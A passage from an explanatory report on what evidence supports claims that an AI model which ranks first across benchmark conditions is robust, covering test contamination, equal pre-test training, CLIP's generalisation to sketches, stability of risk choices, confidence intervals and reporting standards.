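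The result still matters for a claim of first place, because it shows that training on prompts from the right users can give a model a clear advantage. A model that leads on one firm's requests could fall behind on another's if a rival had trained on prompts closer to the second firm's. Anyone making a claim about "user requests" should therefore state whose requests they were and when they were made.

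### Memorised questions

A model can also lead without being more skilled if it saw the test questions during training. It may have memorised the answers and may recognise the questions even when they are altered, so contamination of the original test can raise its scores on every variant made from it.

Memorisation could explain the invented scores. Suppose A and B would both score 80 per cent on unfamiliar questions, but A has memorised 600 of the original 1,000. It answers those 600 correctly along with 80 per cent of the other 400, so it scores 92 per cent. After rewording, A still recognises 200 questions and answers 80 per cent of the rest correctly, so it scores 84 per cent. B scores 77. A ranks first both times, by 12 and 7 points, although it is no better than B at the subject.

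A's lead shrinks to 2 points on the newly written questions, where memorised answers don't help. Contamination could explain this, but so could sensitivity to wording in a model that hadn't trained on the test questions. Ranking first on the altered versions therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

Evaluators can make memorised answers useless by altering problems so that the correct answers change. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* does this by giving arithmetic problems new numbers. Its method works out the chain of calculations behind each problem, picks new values, recalculates the answer and rewrites the text. The numbers stay small, so the new versions shouldn't need harder arithmetic.

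The language models DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS lost between 12.2 and 25.8 percentage points of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On MAWPS and MultiArith, which have shorter and more regular problems, most accuracies stayed near or above 98 per cent.

The altered versions came only from problems that a model had first answered correctly. Some of the loss would therefore appear even if the numbers stayed the same, because a model that got a problem right by luck may miss it on a second attempt. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the loss on GSM8K, because the loss was small on MAWPS and MultiArith, where problems were selected in the same way. It could still have a larger effect on GSM8K, whose problems are longer. The results are consistent with memorised answers, but also with models making more mistakes when long calculations involve unfamiliar numbers.

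Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change its type, and a model can gain an advantage from having been trained on that type. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean adding task-relevant material to a model's training data without including any test questions. They don't regard this as cheating, but they show that it distorts comparisons, because a model may lead only because it was trained more for that kind of test.

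### Whether the test is new to the model

A test can be out-of-distribution for one model but not for another. Researchers built ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R from sketches and other renditions of objects so that they would differ from ImageNet's photographs. But CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including many sketches. A CLIP model that ranks first on sketches may therefore be beating models trained on hardly any. In the study that used two original tests, training data explained most of CLIP's apparent effective robustness.

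*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports near-copies of 3.1 per cent of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, a collection used to train CLIP models, but of only 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on images with a close match in its training data. Its accuracy was 35 per cent for sketches with no similar counterpart and as high as 69 per cent for duplicates.

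They then added ImageNet's training images to a version of LAION with about 200 million images, and deleted the 8.3 million images that were more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was. CLIP, trained from scratch on the remaining images, scored 44.8 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2 per cent without the deletion. A similar deletion for ImageNet-R lowered CLIP's score on that test from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14 per cent on the sketches, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

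The researchers acknowledged that this left a gap in the argument. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the deletion removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and cars, so CLIP could still have learned how sketches depict objects in general.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in a successor study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by removing the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train a program to sort other images. At least 6.4 per cent of the earlier study's reduced training data turned out to be renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only and compared it with CLIP models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the tests.

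| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions did slightly better on natural images than CLIP trained with them, but less than half as well on renditions. The ratio was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more natural images would probably not have closed the gap.

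The two results are compatible. The earlier one shows that CLIP doesn't need a near-copy of a test image, and the later one shows that it does need examples of the style. CLIP therefore generalises to new sketches, but its high score on ImageNet-Sketch doesn't show that it would classify images accurately in a style missing from its training data. Scores like this one are nevertheless the evidence for the claim that it handles unfamiliar kinds of image.

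### Giving every model the same preparation

Researchers usually can't remove familiar material from a finished model's training data, but they can give every model the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model on practice questions from each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on test questions from the same benchmark.

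Without this preparation, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so two typical benchmarks rank about 440 of those pairs in opposite orders. With equal preparation, the average tau rose to 0.76, which reduces that number to about 220. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

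Much of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to come from differences in how much training models have had for each kind of test. If models are tested without further training, the one that ranks first may simply have had the most training for that kind of test, and its lead may not carry over to a test for which it had less.

The improved agreement is weaker evidence that closely matched models rank consistently across benchmarks. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a large model will usually beat a tiny one once both have learned the format. After preparation, a single underlying factor accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 70 per cent. This factor rose with the amount of computing used in training. These broad differences alone could produce a high tau, even if the top few models changed places from one benchmark to another.

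Unlike most leaderboards, the method measures what a model could do after adaptation, which matters to a firm that plans to train the model further. A firm that will use a model without further training needs the ordinary score, as Zhang and colleagues accept. They also point out that many benchmarks have no practice questions and that some commercial developers don't make such training easy.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) presents a method that needs no practice questions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers and adjusts to earn more. The model first learns the format from one question with a known answer. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, and earns a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often over repeated attempts.

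In their results for three mathematics tests, models ranked without preparation came in much the same order on GSM8K and on GSM-plus-mini, which contains altered versions of GSM8K problems. The order on MathQA, a separate test, was quite different. A developer who had checked a model's rank only on altered GSM8K problems would therefore have found it stable but learned little about its rank on another mathematics test. After preparation, the GSM8K order agreed with the orders on both other tests.

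Wang and Heckel also compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. Those versions scored 27 percentage points higher than the base model on average before preparation, but this lead almost disappeared afterwards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, however, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept its advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity. This may be right, but they prepared the models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that some of the other versions had received, so the base model may have caught up by learning to reason better. Practice on the test questions could also have inflated the scores, but when they prepared models on only half of the questions, the scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

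### Stable answers and new decisions

In safety work, evaluators often want to predict how a model will behave in situations unlike the test. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) examined how willing language models are to take risks. In the basic test, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of winning 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount is varied to find the point at which the model switches from one option to the other. A model that maximises its average winnings switches at about 10 tokens, and a cautious one switches at a lower amount.

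They repeated each choice 50 times and then made changes that shouldn't matter. They rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, added a true or irrelevant sentence in 31 ways, reversed the order of the options, asked about the sure amounts together or separately, and varied the format of the answer. The table shows how far the switching point moved, in tokens. The first row gives standard deviations, and the others give differences between the highest and lowest values.

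| Change | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Rewritten prompts | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentences | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok were almost perfectly stable. Larger figures here mean more movement, so Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable. The rows for rewritten prompts and added sentences cover only the 80 per cent of versions that agreed best, so a few versions may have had larger effects.

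The researchers then varied the average value of the gambles from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8 per cent of the average winnings for certainty. Gemini's figure rose from about 5 to 15 per cent, so it would accept a sure $8.5 million in place of a gamble worth $10 million on average. Dozens of irrelevant changes had barely affected either model, but both became more cautious when the stakes, which are relevant to the choice, increased.

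Many people would want a model to be more cautious when the stakes are higher, but this can make its behaviour hard to predict from low-stakes tests. Mikaelson and colleagues describe a fund manager who tests a model with a small sum before trusting it with a whole portfolio. Repeating or rewording the small trial would not have shown the manager that the model would act differently with more money.

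Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate the average winnings of each option and choose the larger, which gives the same answer however the question is phrased. In more realistic scenarios, they found that models were less stable when the prompt left it unclear whether to maximise a quantity or hold back. If their explanation is right, the stability comes from a method for solving one type of problem, and evaluators can't assume that a model will use it elsewhere. They also acknowledge that choices in artificial gambles may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

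## What evidence would support each form of the claim

A developer who calls a model robust because it ranked first in every condition could mean any of six things. The table lists these claims roughly in order of how much evidence they need, and calls the developer's model Model A.

| Claim | Data needed | Statistic | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranked first on these tests | Every model's score in every condition | Rank in each condition | A rival scored higher in any condition |
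| A is better than its rivals in each tested condition | Every model's answer to every question | A's lead over each rival in each condition, from paired comparisons | The interval for any lead lies wholly below zero |
| A loses less than its rivals when a stated feature changes | Every model's answers on the original test and the variant | Difference between A's drop and each rival's | The interval shows that a rival's drop is smaller |
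| A loses less than expected for its accuracy | Scores on both tests for many baseline models, some as accurate as A | Effective robustness | A scores clearly below the line on the variant |
| A will stay ahead in new conditions of a stated kind | Results from conditions drawn at random from that kind | Upper limit on the share of conditions A loses, or a rank prediction interval | In a fresh random sample, A loses clearly more often than the claim allows |
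| A generalises better to new kinds of task | Results on many kinds of task that no developer tuned for, after equal preparation | A's average lead, counting each kind of task as one observation | The interval for the average lead lies wholly below zero |

The order is rough because a model can meet a later claim without meeting an earlier one. Model B, for example, loses less than either of its rivals but never ranks first.

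Many results neither support a claim nor refute it, such as A's 2-point lead on the newly written questions, which chance could explain.

### Better in each tested condition

A model's first-place rank on a list of tests is easy to check but can mean almost nothing. One task in *SHELF*, the benchmark of library material, is to group documents by geographic region. GTR-T5-base ranked first of 25 entries on this task with a score of 0.0068, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

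Developers who say that A is *better* also need to say on which questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. If A and B would give the same answers when someone reran the newly written questions, then A is certainly better on those 1,000 questions, by 2 points. It may not be better on similar questions, because the interval for that wider claim runs from −1 to 5. NIST points out that real models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

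Running many tests normally raises the risk of a false positive. A claim that model A ranks first in *every* condition is an exception if the developers named A in advance, because A must pass all the tests for the claim to hold. Each test can therefore keep its ordinary threshold.

A model that really is better may still fail to pass in every condition. If A has an 80 per cent chance of passing in each of five independent conditions, it has only a 33 per cent chance of passing in all five. If A's true lead is 2 points in every condition and the two models disagree on 24 per cent of questions, an 80 per cent chance of passing in one condition requires about 4,700 questions. An 80 per cent chance of passing in all five requires about 8,100 questions per condition.

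### The difference in drops

The claim that one model loses less than another needs its own test, which is simple:

difference in drops = A's drop − B's drop = A's lead on the original test − A's lead on the variant

A dropped 20 points on the newly written questions and B dropped 10, so A's lead shrank by 10 points, from 12 to 2.

The standard error of the 2-point lead is about 1.5 points, as calculated earlier. For the original test, suppose that A alone was right on 16.5 per cent of the questions and B alone on 4.5 per cent. The standard error of the 12-point lead is then about 1.4. The two tests use different questions, so their chance errors are independent and we can combine them:

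standard error of the difference = √(1.4² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points

The 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 14 points. The data therefore support the claim that B loses less than A, even though A ranked first both times.

If the new questions are harder than the old ones and this lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, the effect cancels out when we subtract one model's drop in score from the other's.

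If the variant reuses the original questions, evaluators should calculate the change in the lead question by question. A's lead shrank by 5 points when the questions were reworded. If the chance errors in the two leads have a correlation of 0.8, the interval for that change is about 3 to 7 points. Treating the two tests as unrelated would widen the interval to 1 to 9 points.

A's lead over C fell from 14 points to 12. With similar standard errors, the interval for this 2-point change runs from about −2 to 6, so C's smaller drop than A's could be due to chance.

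Chance can also make the leading model look less robust than it is. Two equally good models will score about 1.2 points apart on 1,000 questions. If both are then tested on new questions, the higher scorer's lead will on average vanish, so it will seem to have lost 1.2 points more than its rival. This effect is too small to explain A's 10 points. When the top models' scores are close, evaluators should choose which pair to compare before seeing the original scores, or measure the starting accuracy again on fresh questions of the original kind.

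### Designing the test

Suppose A's developers want to say that their model is robust to help-desk customers' typing errors. They should first name the target (for example, accuracy), the change (typing errors at the rate found in last year's messages) and the tolerated drop (5 points). NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of AI institutes representing nine countries and the European Union, recommends defining in advance what a test measures, partly because the definition limits what anyone can claim from the results.

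The upper end of the confidence interval for the drop has to fall within the tolerance. Suppose a model loses 3 points because 6 per cent of its answers go from right to wrong and 3 per cent go from wrong to right. With 1,000 questions, the interval runs from just over 1 point to just under 5, so the model meets a tolerance of 5 points. With 100 questions, the interval runs from −3 to 9. The developers could then truthfully report "no significant drop", although the model may have lost 9 points. A rule that accepts any drop that isn't statistically significant therefore favours developers who run small tests.

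Next, the developers fix the conditions, the rivals, the exact versions and settings of all the models, and the decision rule, and publish all this with a date. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* splits the plan in two to answer researchers who object that they can't choose a training method before trying a few. Researchers write down the problem, data, metrics and baselines before training, then the method they have settled on after training but before opening the test data.

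Every model should then get equal tuning. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators mark all answers the same way, but accepts that the best prompt may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do. When *SHELF* tested four language models on sorting documents by subject, changing the prompt and related settings moved one model's score by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and different prompts suited different models. The study chose each model's settings on separate practice data. A fair rule for A and its rivals would be to try the same number of prompts on each, say 20, and choose the best one using questions that don't appear in the test.

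Some of the questions should be new. *SHELF* had language models write its documents in or after November 2025, later than any of the embedding models in its main comparison, so those models can't have trained on them. Its software can produce another set when newer models are released. Using new documents guards against memorisation, but machine-written text may favour some models over others. Evaluators can also keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data* reports that NIST has started a programme that does this, initially for models that handle images and text.

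To find where a model starts to fail, the developers should test it at several rates of typing errors rather than a single rate, for example one, two, four and eight per hundred characters. They should continue past the worst level they expect in use, because B could overtake A just beyond it.

Repeated runs are more useful for some tasks than others. NIST compares two tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid, on which a group of language models averaged about 83 per cent. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between repeated runs of the same question and more from one question to another.

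A model that scores 83 per cent on 1,000 questions could fall anywhere between two extremes. If it has an 83 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, averaging five runs cuts the standard error of its score from 1.2 points to 0.5. If it always gets the same 830 right, repeating the test leaves the standard error at 1.2 points, and only adding questions will reduce it. Developers could find out which extreme their task is closer to by running a small trial with a few repeats.

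The developers should publish the results for every condition, including those A lost and those in which all the models were close to guessing. They should also explain any change to the plan. NAAIMES suggests recording what changed, why, and how it affected the results. Stopping early is one such change. In *SHELF*, the correlation between the rankings on two tasks was only 0.45 for the first nine models to finish, but 0.82 for all 24. Besides being few, the first nine were mostly cheap, small models, so they were a poor sample of the rest.

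Finally, someone with no stake in the result should repeat the test, preferably with new questions. Rerunning the developers' own files will catch calculation errors, but it won't show whether they chose a version of the model that happened to do well on those questions.

### A rule fixed in advance

*SHELF* provides an example of a frozen decision rule in its comparison of model rankings on machine-written and real library documents. *Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* (2024) observed that researchers often validate new benchmarks by checking whether model rankings agree, but have no standard procedure for doing so.

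The real documents were book passages from Project Gutenberg and catalogue records from LCSHBench. There were four forms of the task:

- assigning a subject to a document (classification)
- finding documents on a given subject (retrieval)
- grouping documents by subject (clustering)
- deciding whether two documents share a subject (pairs)

The criteria for passing were set after the classification results were known but before the other three forms were run. A form would pass only if Spearman's correlation was at least 0.6 and the lower end of its 95 per cent interval was above zero. At least three of the four forms had to pass against both collections.

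| Form of the task | Agreement with Gutenberg | Agreement with LCSHBench |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.87 (0.61 to 0.98) | 0.77 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Retrieval | 0.81 (0.59 to 0.91) | 0.90 (0.75 to 0.96) |
| Clustering | 0.92 (0.78 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.85 to 0.98) |
| Pairs | 0.91 (0.74 to 0.96) | 0.94 (0.82 to 0.98) |

All eight comparisons passed. They also passed without three weak models that might have inflated the agreement, although the lowest correlation fell to 0.66 (interval 0.22 to 0.93).

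The rule was lenient. Classification had already passed comfortably, so only two of the other three forms had to pass, and a lower limit just above zero would have shown little more than that the rankings were related. The results were stronger than the rule required, since all eight would have passed with a threshold of 0.75. But the four forms share documents, labels and models, and the study says they are not four independent validations.

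The rule also applied to the whole ranking, so a developer claiming first place would have needed a different rule. The agreement in ranking did not extend to the scores. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the machine-written documents scored 0.88 on other such documents and 0.32 on the Gutenberg passages.

### When the ranking is enough

Few buyers need all this evidence. A firm choosing among A, B and C to answer its own customers' messages can give all three models the same 1,000 recent messages and pick the one that answers best. That takes 3,000 answers. A version of the full design takes 150,000 if it runs all three models five times on two sets of 1,000 questions, with each set clean and at four error rates. The firm also avoids writing new questions, sampling other conditions and paying someone to repeat the work.

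If A and B cost the same and the firm has no other reason to prefer either, it should take the higher scorer, even if the lead is small and not statistically significant. Suppose the interval for A's lead is −1 to 5 points. At the bottom of that range, A would make ten more mistakes than B in every thousand messages, and at the top it would make fifty fewer. The firm has to choose one of them anyway, so waiting for proof would only delay the decision.

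If one model is much cheaper than another, as MiniMax says M2.5 is, a firm choosing between them needs to know the size of the performance gap and its uncertainty interval, which a rank doesn't include.

Official guidance increasingly accepts tests made for one user's purpose. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that hardly anyone can say which of several models is better without knowing the task. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on a standard one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

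After the small test, the firm may say that A gave the most correct answers of the three on 1,000 of its customers' messages from September. It may also use A's score to plan staffing, as long as the messages stay much the same. It has no basis for calling A robust, because it didn't measure how much A's score drops when conditions change. It also has no basis for recommending A to a firm with different customers.

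A developer can similarly save money by making a smaller claim, such as Oh's suggested wording, "ranks first on this benchmark", which needs only a smaller test. A developer who runs only that test but announces the larger claim doesn't have the evidence to support it.

### Reporting standards

Several existing checklists cover parts of this. *REFORMS* (2024) is for researchers in any field who use machine learning. It has 32 questions with guidelines, agreed on by 19 researchers from computing, mathematics, and the social and biomedical sciences. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* explains that some errors leave the reported accuracy correct but exaggerate where and when a model will work. Inferring general robustness from a first-place ranking is an error of this kind. But the checklist was made for scientific studies, and a company announcing a product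 has no obligation to fill it in.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has a rule that applies more directly. Its *Paper Checklist* states that a paper's claims should match its results in how far those results "can be expected to generalize". A paper that tested four variants of one set of questions and claimed "superior generalisation" would seem to break this rule. The rule has limited force, because NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in one part of the conference that answering "no" to some checklist items is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

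That part of the conference is the Evaluations and Datasets track, which NeurIPS broadened in 2026 from an earlier track on datasets and benchmarks. NeurIPS expects authors on this track to state what claims their work supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations, and it welcomes attempts to reproduce or stress-test earlier evaluations. All reviewers on the track must consider each paper's claims about evaluation. This is close to what the six claims in the table need, but the track is for papers about evaluation. A paper that introduces a new model and reports that the model ranked first will usually go to the main track, where NeurIPS asks reviewers more generally whether the claims are well supported.

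Guidance from public institutes deals mostly with how to run a test. NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, open for comment until March 2026, covers choosing objectives, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. Its practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. NAAIMES gives detailed advice on obtaining scores, but its guidance excludes the interpretation of results. It does mention a stricter rule in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to show external validity, meaning that test results carry over to real conditions. Ranking first across several evaluation conditions wouldn't show that on its own.

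Oh thinks that current standards in machine learning put replicability ahead of the question of whether one model is really better than another. He uses medicine as an example. The CONSORT checklist requires researchers to disclose how they ran a clinical trial, while another system, GRADE, rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Machine learning has several counterparts to CONSORT, including the questionnaire for documenting evaluations proposed in *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), but Oh identifies no counterpart to GRADE.

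He also argues that conferences will have to impose any such standard, since authors who write cautiously compete with others who don't. That is plausible, though he offers no data on how much caution disadvantages an author. A conference could start by adding one question to its checklist, asking authors who claim robustness or better generalisation to name the conditions the claim covers and give the drop for every model they compared.
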